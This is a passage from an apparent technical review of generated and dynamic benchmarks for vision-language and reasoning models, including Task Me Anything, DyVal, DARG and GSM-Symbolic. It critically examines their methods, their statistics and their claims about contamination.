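The models did better on cluttered photographs than on images of a few objects in a grid, probably mainly because the questions differ. Those for photographs are about objects, attributes and relations, while many of those for synthetic images are about where something is or how many there are, which was hard for nearly all the models. All three image sources have a generator for questions about attributes, and on these GPT-4o scored 67.0% for grids, 68.7% for tabletop images and 68.0% for photographs. An average over question types can therefore reflect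 the mix of questions as much as the images.

The prompt also made a large difference. On the sticker grids, GPT-4V scored 34.6% with the detailed prompt and 52.4% with the short one. InstructBLIP-7B did worse with the short prompt, dropping from 28.3% to 0.6%. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model presumably gave its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Designers choose the prompt and the scoring rules by hand too, and these choices changed some scores more than the choice of model did.

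#### GPT-4o's weak spots

The researchers then looked at GPT-4o more closely. It was worse at recognising furniture, food and plants that moved or rotated than at recognising moving animals and vehicles. They suggest this is because furniture, food and plants seldom move in real life. Of the attributes, it was worst at colour. It did poorly on relations that involve an interaction in photographs, and on spatial relations in videos.

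They also used active learning to find the five individual items of each type that GPT-4o handled worst:

- For relations in photographs, these were "taller than", "exiting", "pushing", "pushed by" and "between". GPT-4o's accuracy was 51 points lower on them than on random questions of the same type.
- For attributes in photographs, they were "crooked", "power", "lower", "steep" and "glowing", with a drop of 45 points.
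- For rotating objects, they were "fermentation product", "hamper", "tool", "computer keyboard" and "mathematical instrument", with a drop of 22 points.
- For colours in sticker grids, they were purple, brown, red, gray and beige, but the drop was only 5 points.

Some of these may be problems with the labels. Few people would call anything on a table a "fermentation product", and a model might recognise a bottle of wine without choosing that option. "Power" is a strange attribute for an object in a photograph. Before acting on such a list, a developer would need to look at the instances and retest the items on new instances, since a search for the worst of many items will also pick up some that did badly by chance.

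### How far to trust the answers

The two annotators' scores of 92% to 100% are for instances from the random set, and the lowest was for naming a rotating object. These scores are good evidence that most of the stored answers are correct and that people can see what they need to answer the questions. High scores are more surprising for the photographs and real videos, whose scene graphs have the gaps and errors that caused problems in GQA and AGQA. The multiple-choice format probably helps. If a graph omits a cup, the question is faulty only when the cup is among the options and would also be a correct answer.

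To test whether results on synthetic images carry over to real ones, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on one skill, such as counting or recognising objects, and compared the rankings across image sources. All but one of the rank correlations were between 0.77 and 0.94, where 1 means identical order. The exception was 0.64, for the video models' recognition of objects in tabletop scenes and in real videos. They conclude that the system measures skills that don't depend on the type of image.

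The figures support this, but they come from the six image models and seven video models in the database. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that two adjacent models have swapped ranks, and a correlation of 0.77 could easily be chance. The models also varied widely in quality, which makes two tests more likely to rank them in the same order, so the correlation is less useful to a developer choosing between two strong models.

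All of these rankings come from the same system, which the researchers compared with one outside benchmark, TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs. Across six models, the rank correlation with TallyQA was 0.71 for counting in sticker grids and 0.54 for counting in tabletop images. Neither correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.27), though the researchers take them as validation. LLaVA-13B came first on all three tests, but InstructBLIP-13B came third on TallyQA, fifth on the sticker grids and last on the tabletop images.

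### Why 750 million instances are not 750 million tests

According to Zhang and colleagues, the system can generate over 750 million instances, compared with 3,217 in MMBench and 11,550 in MMMU. Their own tables count plans, each of which can produce many instances, and the total is about 793 million:

| Source | Generators | Example question | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker grids | 5 | How many pink beverages are there in the image? | 223.8 million |
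| Tabletop images | 11 | What is the smallest object in the image? | 454.2 million |
| Tabletop videos | 6 | What is the moving object in the video? | 114.2 million |
| Photographs | 3 | What is the flat object that is on the brown and wood table? | 68,964 |
| Real videos | 3 | What action is the person doing while laughing at something? | 1.2 million |

More than 99% of the plans come from 14 templates that combine two objects, such as "What is the object to the left of the telephone?" The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of object categories. With 337 categories, there are 113,232 ways to pick one object and a different one as its landmark, and one more category would add 674. Varying the positions and attributes multiplies the number again, but the model still only has to find one object by its position relative to another.

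Fewer than one plan in 10,000 uses photographs, but only photographs and real videos can show people riding, pushing or looking at things, because the synthetic scenes contain only objects side by side. For their random test, the researchers took the same number of plans from each generator. Sampling equally from all the plans would have produced a test made up almost entirely of questions about pairs of objects in synthetic scenes.

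The number of question types and the size of the vocabulary are better measures of what the system can test. People wrote all 28 generators and chose and annotated all 1,996 3D models. No question type tests whether a model can read a sign or explain why something is happening, and GQA has the same gaps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system tests perception and not complex reasoning. Users can add 3D models, which immediately work with all the relevant templates. Adding a question type, however, requires writing Python code, and the researchers note that this excludes people who have good ideas for tests but can't program.

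A large number of instances also doesn't guarantee that a test is fresh. The tabletop scenes can be new each time, but the photographs come from a dataset that has been public since 2016, so a model may have seen them in training even if the question is new. The program makes the same instances whenever it is given the same source data and random seed, so anyone who wants fresh ones has to use a new seed. Zhang and colleagues also warn about training on the generator, which a new seed doesn't prevent.

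### BYO-Eval: changing one thing at a time

*BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) argues that because Task Me Anything uses scene graphs as an intermediate step between the task and the image, users lose control of visual conditions such as lighting and viewpoint. If a model does badly on questions about rotating chairs, the cause might be the rotation, the distance from the camera or another object blocking the view.

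The criticism is partly right. The camera in the tabletop scenes is fixed, so viewpoint doesn't vary at random there. But a plan records neither the lighting nor the distance to the camera, so a user can't ask how accuracy changes with them. Zhang and colleagues mention that scene graphs could include lighting, but the first version of their system doesn't do this.

Arnould and colleagues vary chosen visual parameters and keep the rest constant. The user writes a settings file that gives each parameter, such as blur, light, resolution, or the distance and angle of the camera, either one value or a range. The program then renders every combination of these values several times in Blender. To test counting under blur, for example, it combines one to four objects with five levels of blur. If accuracy falls from one level to the next, the added blur is the likely cause.

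They tried this on eight models with scenes of chess pieces and playing cards. These are some of the results, all from 2025:

- **Number of objects.** GPT-4.1 counted 94% of the chess scenes correctly when there were one to four pieces, 75% with five to nine, and 54% with 10 to 21. The open model Llama 4 Scout fell from 75% to 27%.
- **Type of scene.** GPT-4.1 tended to count slightly too many chess pieces but too few cards. With 10 to 15 cards, it was short by more than one on average.
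- **Camera distance.** GPT-4.1 identified 68% of single chess pieces at the normal distance, and 56% when the distance varied from 1.7 to 7.5 metres.
- **Size of the board.** When a single piece stood on a board of four by four squares, Llama 4 Scout located it correctly only 29% of the time. It consistently named rows and columns that didn't exist, as if the board had the usual eight by eight squares.

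Only a test that changes the board would reveal the last of these errors. Assuming the board's size causes no mistakes on a standard board, so an overall score for "localisation" would not show that the model was relying on knowledge of chess as well as the image.

The method is also cheap and fast. One experiment, with 210 images and GPT-4.1, cost $0.44 and took about 12 minutes. But it gains its precision by covering only two games and three basic skills (counting, locating and identifying). Because it holds everything else constant, its results apply only to the conditions tested. Even the direction of an error can change with the scene, as it did between chess and cards.

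Arnould and colleagues checked their synthetic images against 80 photographs of real chess scenes with one to eight pieces. For six of the eight models, the counts on real and synthetic images had a correlation above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers averaged the counts for each number of pieces before comparing them. That left eight points per model, and the averages will rise together for any model that reports more pieces when there are more. A model that was always right on the synthetic images and always one too high on the photographs would have a perfect correlation. Gemma 3 12B's result may be more telling, since its rank correlation was only 0.64 even on this easy test.

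### Generate Any Scene: the process in reverse

Task Me Anything treats the picture as correct and tests a model's answers to questions about it. *Generate Any Scene* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, tests models that make pictures. It starts with a scene graph that describes no existing image. The program picks a structure with a chosen number of objects, attributes and relations, fills it with words, and adds features of the whole scene, such as an art style or a viewpoint. It then converts the graph into a prompt, for instance "a red mug on a white plate, in the style of an oil painting", and an image generator produces a picture from it. Templates turn the same graph into questions with known answers, such as what colour the mug is. A vision-language model answers them from the picture, and wrong answers suggest that the picture doesn't match the prompt.

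The vocabulary can be much larger because nobody has to supply a photograph or a 3D model for each word. It has 28,787 objects, 1,494 attributes and 10,492 relations, mostly from existing dictionaries and datasets. Many random combinations are implausible, but an optional filter can remove them.

Gao and colleagues used such prompts to test 12 models that generate images, nine that generate videos and five that generate 3D objects. On one of the question-based measures, the image generator DALL-E 3 scored 0.42 out of 1, while the next best model scored 0.28. They also used the questions to train a small image generator, rewarding it for each picture according to the share of questions that a vision-language model answered correctly. This raised the generator's score on a separate benchmark, DPG-Bench, from 78.5 to 80.5. A version trained with CLIP, a common measure of how well an image fits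 a text, scored 79.7. The paper's abstract gives the advantage over CLIP as 5%, but these scores differ by less than one point.

The correct answers in this system are certain only for the scene that the prompt describes. A vision-language model judges whether the picture shows that scene, and the training experiment used a small one, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If it can't identify which of two mugs is in front, it may mark down a correct picture or reward a wrong one. Task Me Anything had found that spatial relations and counting were among the main weaknesses of models of this kind.

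## DyVal: reasoning problems generated from random graphs

Task Me Anything tests whether a model can recognize what is in a picture, and its designers left out complex reasoning. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *DyVal* to test reasoning with generated problems in mathematics, logic and algorithms. They wanted new problems because of contamination, and adjustable difficulty because a fixed test soon becomes too easy for models. DyVal handles only text, but later multimodal work builds on it.

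### From a tree to a problem in words

Each problem starts as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is a graph with one-way links and no loops. This suits multi-step reasoning, where each result depends on earlier results and never on itself. Zhu and colleagues write the method as

A = F(G(C))

C stands for the constraints, which specify the numbers and operations the program may use and the size of the graph. G is the generation algorithm, which builds a random graph within those constraints. F is the description function, which turns the graph into sentences and adds a question. A is the whole procedure for one type of task.

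For arithmetic the graph is a tree. A small one might come about like this:

1. The program starts at the top, with a node it calls aaf, and randomly picks subtraction. The node therefore needs two nodes below it, aac and aae.
2. It picks addition for aac and a square root for aae. Addition takes two numbers and a square root takes one, so the tree gets three leaves.
3. It gives the leaves random values from 1 to 10: aaa is 7, aab is 6 and aad is 9.
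4. It works back up the tree. The sum is 13, the square root is 3, and the difference is 10, which it stores as the correct answer.
5. It writes a sentence for each node. The addition becomes "aac gets its value by adding together the value of aaa and aab".

The prompt ends with instructions to find the value of aaf, accurate to 0.01%, and put it between triple angle brackets. The correct answer is computed from the graph, much as CLEVR computes answers with functional programs, so nobody has to annotate it.

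The program can describe the nodes starting from the leaves, starting from the final result, or in random order. All three versions contain the same facts, but in the last two the model may have to search for the sentence it needs next.

### Seven tasks and four levels

| Task | What the model has to find | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | the value at the top of a tree of calculations | a number |
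| Linear equations | x and y in two equations, where a tree may supply a coefficient | two numbers |
| Boolean logic | the value of a statement built with "and", "or" and "not" | true or false |
| Deductive logic | what the premises imply about a conclusion | true, false or undetermined |
| Abductive logic | what the conclusion implies about a premise | true, false or undetermined |
| Reachability | whether the links lead from one node to another | true or false |
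| Maximum sum path | the highest total of node values on a route between two nodes | a number |

Reachability and maximum sum path use general graphs, in which several links can lead to the same node. The other tasks use trees.

Designers can make a tree problem harder by making the tree deeper or wider, and a general graph problem harder by adding nodes and links. They can also add random links to a tree or insert irrelevant sentences. When Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, varying these settings one at a time, depth had the largest effect on tree problems.

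The main experiment uses four difficulty levels. For most tree tasks, the depth and width are 2 and 2 at the easiest level, then 3 and 2, 3 and 3, and 4 and 2. The general graphs have 7, 10, 15 and 20 nodes at the same four levels.

### The chance of generating the same tree twice

Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives the probability that two independently generated trees are identical. A tree of depth *d* and width *w* has w^(d−1) leaves, and the number of operations above them is (w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1). If the program chooses from *k* operations and *n* leaf values, two trees match at any one operation with probability 1/k and at any one leaf with probability 1/n. Everything has to match, so

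P = 1 / (k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1)))

At the hardest level of arithmetic, k = 6, n = 10, d = 4 and w = 2. The tree has seven operations and eight leaves, so P = 1/(6⁷ × 10⁸), or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The paper's figure of around 10⁻¹⁵ is too low, but repeats would be negligible at either value.

More seriously, the theorem assumes that every operation takes two inputs, but squares and square roots take only one. If the program picks all six operations equally often, one tree in 27 will be a chain of three squares or roots above a single number. Only 80 such chains exist, so two random trees would be the same chain about once in 58,000 pairs. Two tests of 500 questions form 250,000 pairs and would share about four questions. The true chance of a match is therefore far higher than 10⁻¹⁴, though a few repeated questions would hardly change a score.

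Even a correct theorem of this kind would rule out only exact copies of test problems. A model could still benefit from training on other problems from the same generator, and Zhu and colleagues' own results show how large that benefit can be. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 samples per task from the three easier levels of abductive logic and reachability, then tested it on the hardest level. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 85% on abductive logic and from 50% to 97% on reachability. The reachability test graphs had 20 nodes and the training graphs had at most 15, so no test graph can have appeared in the fine-tuning data.

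GPT-3.5 may well have learnt to search a graph, since it did well on larger graphs than it had trained on. But the result is little evidence of how it would do if the same problem were described as roads between towns. Showing it the format through three solved examples in the prompt, with no further training, also raised its accuracy on the hardest reachability problems from 49% to 82%. The same technique lowered its accuracy on linear equations from 15% to 2%.

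In their survey, Chen and colleagues propose measuring whether a public generator stays useful after models have trained on its output by the "collision rate", the overlap between two independently generated versions of a test. The reachability experiment would look safe by this measure. They also warn that publishing rule-generated data can lead to models being trained on the generator's output, which is closer to what happened to GPT-3.5.

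### What the 2023 models could do

Zhu and colleagues generated 500 samples for each dataset and repeated the evaluation three times with different random seeds. They tested eight models, all from 2023 or earlier. The table shows how the two best models' accuracy changed from the easiest level to the hardest when the leaves were described first.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 98.0% → 79.3% | 95.0% → 72.4% |
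| Linear equations | 56.3% → 38.8% | 36.2% → 13.8% |
| Boolean logic | 100% → 96.0% | 99.8% → 99.4% |
| Deductive logic | 100% → 96.2% | 81.9% → 56.4% |
| Reachability | 83.7% → 63.0% | 59.5% → 49.4% |
| Maximum sum path | 37.3% → 16.7% | 29.5% → 5.1% |

Accuracy mostly fell as the graphs grew, but Boolean logic was easy for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at every level. In abductive logic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 64.7% by the third level, while GPT-3.5's rose from 37.9% to 56.1%. GPT-3.5's accuracy may have risen because the mix of correct answers changes as the trees get larger, which can raise the score of a model that gives one answer more often, even if it reasons no better.

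The order of the sentences sometimes mattered as much as the size of the graph. On abductive logic at the second level, GPT-4 scored 79% when the leaves were described first and 49% in the reverse order. On the hardest reachability problems, it scored higher in the reverse order, with 77% compared to 63%. The paper's text describes this difference as a drop, which contradicts its table.

Zhu and colleagues also recruited 82 people with at least a bachelor's degree, although the paper's table of participants adds up to 100. Each person answered five problems from each mathematics and logic dataset at the hardest level. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat the human average on most of these tasks, although GPT-4 struggled with linear equations and abductive logic. The researchers suggest that such problems are harder for people than for models, which seems right, since keeping track of a dozen nodes with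 names like aaf is tedious and any slip makes the answer wrong. The results therefore reflect care and patience more than the limits of human reasoning, and the researchers caution that the study may not show people at their best.

### Why four models scored zero

Flan-T5-large, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B scored zero on all seven tasks. All of them except Flan-T5-large had excellent scores on existing benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that contamination or poor training data may explain the contrast.

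However, a model that cannot reason should still get some true-or-false questions right. On a version of reachability with equal numbers of both answers, GPT-3.5 answered "True" every time and scored exactly 50% at every level. To score zero on Boolean logic and reachability, a model has to be wrong nearly every time or fail to give an answer that the scoring program can read. The second is much more likely, because the models that scored zero were small and the prompt required an unusual answer format.

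Llama2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta, shows how missing answers can affect a score. On the easiest reachability problems, about 40% of its replies were "True", almost none were "False", and the rest contained no answer. Its accuracy was between 22% and 27%, well below what guessing would achieve. On larger graphs, it answered "True" more often and its accuracy rose.

The evidence is more direct for one of the four, WizardMath. *Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* (2024) reports testing its smaller, 7B version on DyVal's arithmetic. The researchers read the model's answer from the words after "The answer is", as WizardMath's own evaluation code does. The 7B model scored between 71% and 74% at the easiest level, depending on the order of the sentences. Contamination can hardly explain why a larger version of the same model would get nothing right.

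At the hardest level, the 7B model scored only 8% to 20%, compared with about 70% for GPT-3.5 in DyVal's experiment. This steep fall fits the suspicion that the model's benchmark scores overstated its ability, but a small model with no contamination would probably show a similar fall.

Marking problems may also have lowered GPT-4's scores. Zhu and colleagues print one example of each of five types of failure. In all three examples from abductive logic, GPT-4's answer ("N/A", for undetermined) matches the answer given as correct. In one of them, GPT-4 left out an angle bracket, which may be why the program rejected it. In another, "N/A" is wrong by DyVal's own rules, which make the premise false. These could be misprints, but if they aren't, DyVal marked some of GPT-4's correct answers as errors and stored some wrong answers as correct.

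### DyVal's output as training data

Zhu and colleagues also used the generator to improve a model. They fine-tuned Llama2-13B-chat on problems from all seven tasks, each with a step-by-step solution. The program can write these solutions from the order in which it computed the nodes. The trees in the training problems had a depth of three, and some problems included extra links or irrelevant sentences.

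Llama2-13B-chat then did better on new DyVal problems and on six existing benchmarks. Two of these contain math word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), two test logic (FOLIO and RACO), and two test algorithms. The gains on existing benchmarks are more interesting because people wrote GSM8K's questions in ordinary language, without node names or angle brackets. The researchers note that a GSM8K question can be read as a tree of depth two or three, so the training may have carried over to problems with a similar structure.

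The gains on DyVal's own problems are harder to interpret because the model scored zero on reachability before fine-tuning in this experiment, but about 39% on graphs of the same size in the main experiment. Some of the improvement was probably just the model learning to answer in the required format.

Training on generated problems has since become common. *Frontier Learning* (2026), for example, trained small models on five types of generated problem from a collection called Reasoning Gym.

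### DARG: starting from existing questions

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that every new task needs its own generation algorithm and that tasks without a clear structure are hard to add. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) similarly criticizes DyVal's rules for being hand-crafted and specific to each task.

The wording of DyVal's problems is another limitation. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite an arithmetic problem as a story about crates in a warehouse. The result was livelier, but they had no reliable way to check that the story still matched the calculation, so they left the idea for later.

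Zhang, Chen and Yang (2024), in *DARG*, found a way to do this check. They also avoided inventing problems from nothing, by taking the graph from an existing question. For GSM8K, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a question and writes down its reasoning graph, in which the nodes are numbers and the links are operations. A program computes the answer from the graph. If this differs from the published answer, GPT-4 Turbo has to try again.
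2. Another program makes the graph harder. It can use larger numbers, add steps to the longest chain of reasoning, or widen the graph with extra branches. To add a step, it splits a starting number in two, so that "6 pens" might become "4 pens and then 2 more". It then computes the new answer.
3. GPT-4 Turbo writes a new word problem from the graph, with original questions and their graphs as examples of the style.
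4. A language model writes code to solve the new problem, and a computer runs the code. If the result doesn't match the answer from the graph, the text goes back for correction.

Fixed rules thus control the difficulty and the answer, while a language model supplies the wording. DyVal's successor, Meta Probing Agents, relies more on models, with one agent transforming existing problems and another checking them, according to *DynaCode* (2025).

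Zhang, Chen and Yang inspected a sample of the new GSM8K questions and found that, with the code check, 92.5% had a solution that matched the graph, compared with 37.5% when the language model only reviewed its own work. They took the sample from questions that GPT-4 Turbo had got wrong, which are more likely to be faulty, so the error rate in the whole set may be below 7.5%. However, the check may remove some valid questions that are difficult to read, because it keeps only those that a language model with a code interpreter can solve as intended.

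All 15 models they tested did worse on the harder versions. These are the results for two of the best models of early 2024:

| Version of GSM8K | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Four extra steps in depth | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Four extra branches in width | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| Largest increase in numerical complexity | 39.2% | 67.8% |

Zhang, Chen and Yang suggest that contamination of the original benchmark may partly explain the drops in scores. The experiment can't show this, because the new questions are also harder, and even a model that had never seen GSM8K would do worse on them. Chen and colleagues point out that a drop in scores on any dynamic test is a sign of contamination only if the difficulty stays stable. DARG could keep it stable by changing the numbers and the story but not the size of the graph.

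DARG reduces hand design, but people still have to decide what the nodes and links mean for each dataset. The researchers did this for three datasets besides GSM8K. In one of them, the model follows a list of movements and says whether they lead back to the starting point, and each node is a movement. When the program split movements to make the list 16 longer, most models' accuracy fell by over 40 points on questions whose answer was "yes", but stayed fairly stable when the answer was "no".

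### Newer models on similar problems

The small models of 2023 did badly on Boolean logic. At the hardest level, where a full tree has eight leaves, Vicuna-13B got about 30% and Llama2-13B-chat between 11% and 16%. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar task, with trees of up to 32 leaves. Its main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, scored over 98% when it reasoned step by step. Without written reasoning, it got 59% on the largest trees. This task uses one nested expression instead of DyVal's scattered sentences, but problems of this size are now easy even for a small model that can reason step by step in writing.

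Reachability is still hard if the graph is large enough. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) builds graphs from citations between scientific papers published after the models' training cut-offs. The model has to determine whether a chain of citations connects two papers. Each graph has at least two separate parts of 100 to 250 papers each, whereas DyVal's largest graphs have 20 nodes. The description of the graph is embedded in about 200,000 tokens (word pieces) of text, most of it irrelevant.

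When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question and did no better than guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the eight models, had an accuracy over all question types of 83% to 87% for chains of up to 16 papers and 59% for chains of 32. The tests used at most 100 questions per setting, so small differences between models mean little.

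Tran and Saparov then checked whether the weaker models were giving up early. In a multiple-choice version, where exactly one of four papers was reachable, GPT-5.6 Luna got 68%. When they added a fifth option, that none was reachable, which was never correct, Luna chose it 85 times out of 100 and its accuracy fell to 14%. Luna also wrote about half as much reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

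## GSM-Symbolic and DynaMath: mathematics questions with changeable parts

DARG deliberately made existing questions harder. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the difficulty constant by changing only the names and numbers in published questions. DynaMath applies the same idea to questions with a figure. Unlike DyVal, both generators start from questions that people wrote, so the wording is ordinary, but someone has to convert each question into a template by hand.

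### From one problem to a template

GSM-Symbolic's questions come from GSM8K, whose problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, a collection of 62 toys is made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, and the solver must find how many balls are in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

To turn such a problem into a template, the annotators:

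1. mark the parts that can vary, which here are the names and the numbers of blocks, animals, rings and toys in total;
2. give each part a range, such as 5 to 100 for the blocks, animals and rings, 100 to 500 for the total and 85 to 200 for the answer;
3. state the conditions that keep the question valid. In this case the four kinds of toy have to add up to the total. In problems with division, a common condition is that the numbers divide evenly, so that nobody ends up with half a toy.

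A program can now pick 40 blocks, 25 animals, 15 rings and a total of 200, and compute an answer of 120 balls. It can't use 60 blocks, 50 animals, 30 rings and a total of 120, because the answer would be −20 balls.

Another program checks that no original value remains in the template by accident, that the original values meet the conditions, and that they give the original answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues also read ten generated questions from each template, and after the experiment they reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

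GSM-Symbolic introduces 100 templates and generates 50 questions from each. This gives 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and every version should need the same reasoning.

### What happened to the scores

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
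|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In GSM-Symbolic's table, 22 models did worse with new names and numbers and three did better, although the text states that all models did worse. Scores stayed closer to those on the original questions when only the names changed. Scores also varied among the 50 versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also concluded more broadly that these models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

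The templates can also make a problem harder by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If an extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24. If a second clause also takes 25% off any bill over $10, it costs $18. Most models did much worse with two extra clauses, but o1-preview did not.

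Mirzadeh and colleagues also used the harder templates for a small test of training on generated questions. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra clause. The model improved slightly on test questions with one extra clause and got worse on those with two. GPT-3.5 had gained far more from training on DyVal's reachability problems, probably because those problems all share one template, while Phi-3.5-mini trained on 50 templates that did not appear in the test.

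### Is the drop real?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued that the variation among the 50 versions is to be expected. If a model has a 74% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will vary with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.74 × 0.26), or 4.4 points. Llama3-8b-instruct, which got 74% on the original questions, had a standard deviation of only 2.9 points across the versions, probably because some templates were easy for it in every version and others were hard.

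The score on the original questions is also uncertain because there are only 100 of them, and generating more variants doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Ivanova and colleagues accounted for it when testing each model's drop. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 did not differ significantly. Two sets of seven less closely related models gave weak evidence of an overall drop (p = 0.047 and p = 0.078).

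Two of the four significant results are doubtful. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have the same scores and standard deviations on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, but their scores on the original questions differ by 17 and 13 points. This looks like a copying error, and correcting it could remove one of the three drops and the one gain.

#### Larger numbers

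Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the toy template can't produce its own original question. The original total was 62 and the answer was 14, but the template's ranges for them start at 100 and 85. Larger numbers make arithmetic slips more likely, so even a model that had never seen GSM8K might do worse on the new questions. The template may therefore have low fidelity, meaning that changing the question changes an uncontaminated model's result.

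To estimate the size of this effect, they gave two models simple additions. They calculated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three steps of the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original values. This 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, which may not be typical.

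Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but the score fell by eight. Arithmetic slips therefore seem to explain some of this model's drop but not most of it.

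#### The reply, and a rerun

In the same revision, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied with a different view of reasoning, in which someone who truly understands a grade-school problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it. They therefore object to treating each answer as a weighted coin toss, and they show that Gemma2-9b sometimes failed a question with new names after solving the original. In their own test, which treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact, most of the drops are significant. They concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

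The reply supports the claim that these models were not perfectly reliable, which few would dispute. It gives less support to the suggestion of contamination, which requires the models to score higher on the published questions than on equally hard new ones.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. Eight models, not including Gemma-7b, individually had a significant change. The researchers also compared all the numbers in the questions and confirmed that the new ones tend to be larger. After they controlled for this, the change remained significant for only four of the eight.

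Długosz and colleagues then tried four new formats for the solved examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the change in score was no longer significant with any of the new formats. When the models wrote Python code and a computer did the arithmetic, large numbers no longer affected the scores. For two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than learnt patterns. For others, they suggest different causes, such as weak arithmetic in Phi-2. All the models in the rerun are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

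So there is little evidence that memorisation generally inflated these models' scores. But with 100 original questions, a real drop of five points could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the results don't rule out contamination.

### Irrelevant statements

Accuracy dropped most when the researchers added a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

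Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that these drops are statistically significant for every model. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question that left out the extra statement generally didn't help the stronger models, but some weaker ones improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them.

Another possibility is that the models treated the statement as relevant because people seldom mention a detail for no reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new statements. GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it rejected a statement that a price had been different last month, because a reader might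 be unsure which price to use.

The drops on the full set were about as large as in 2024. On the filtered set they were between zero and two points, and none was statistically significant. The result was similar when Claude Opus 4.6 filtered the statements, though it kept about three times as many and often disagreed with GPT-5.5.

This is good evidence that ambiguity causes much of the effect. However, the filter may also have removed the statements most likely to mislead a model, and with 117 questions a small drop would be hard to detect. The kiwi problem also doesn't seem ambiguous, because small kiwis still count toward the total. The rerun does show that a generator can produce a flawed question even when its arithmetic is correct. The program keeps the old answer on the assumption that the new statement changes nothing, so someone has to check that readers would agree.

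### DynaMath: redrawing the figure

*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses templates for questions that need a picture. The researchers started with 501 seed questions. They took 227 from existing datasets, and either collected the rest from the internet and other public sources or wrote them themselves. Over half of the seed questions are at high-school level and about a third are at undergraduate level. Science and engineering students wrote down how they would solve each question, and these notes became the basis for a separate Python program for each question.

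One DynaMath seed question shows the graph of f(x) = |x − a|, a V shape with its corner at x = a, and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. A function isn't differentiable at a sharp corner, so the answer is "no" if a is zero and "yes" otherwise. The question is written as a program that picks a value for a, draws the graph and computes the answer. Of the 501 programs, 470 change the figure in this way, and the other 31 keep a fixed image and change only the text.

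Zou and colleagues list seven kinds of variation:

- **numbers**, such as the values the model has to calculate with;
- **geometry**, including shapes, angles, sizes and positions;
- **the type of function**, for instance linear or quadratic;
- **colours** of objects and curves;
- **symbols**, such as the mathematical operation;
- **the structure of a graph**, meaning which points in a network are connected;
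- **real-life content**, such as the calendar or playing cards in a problem.

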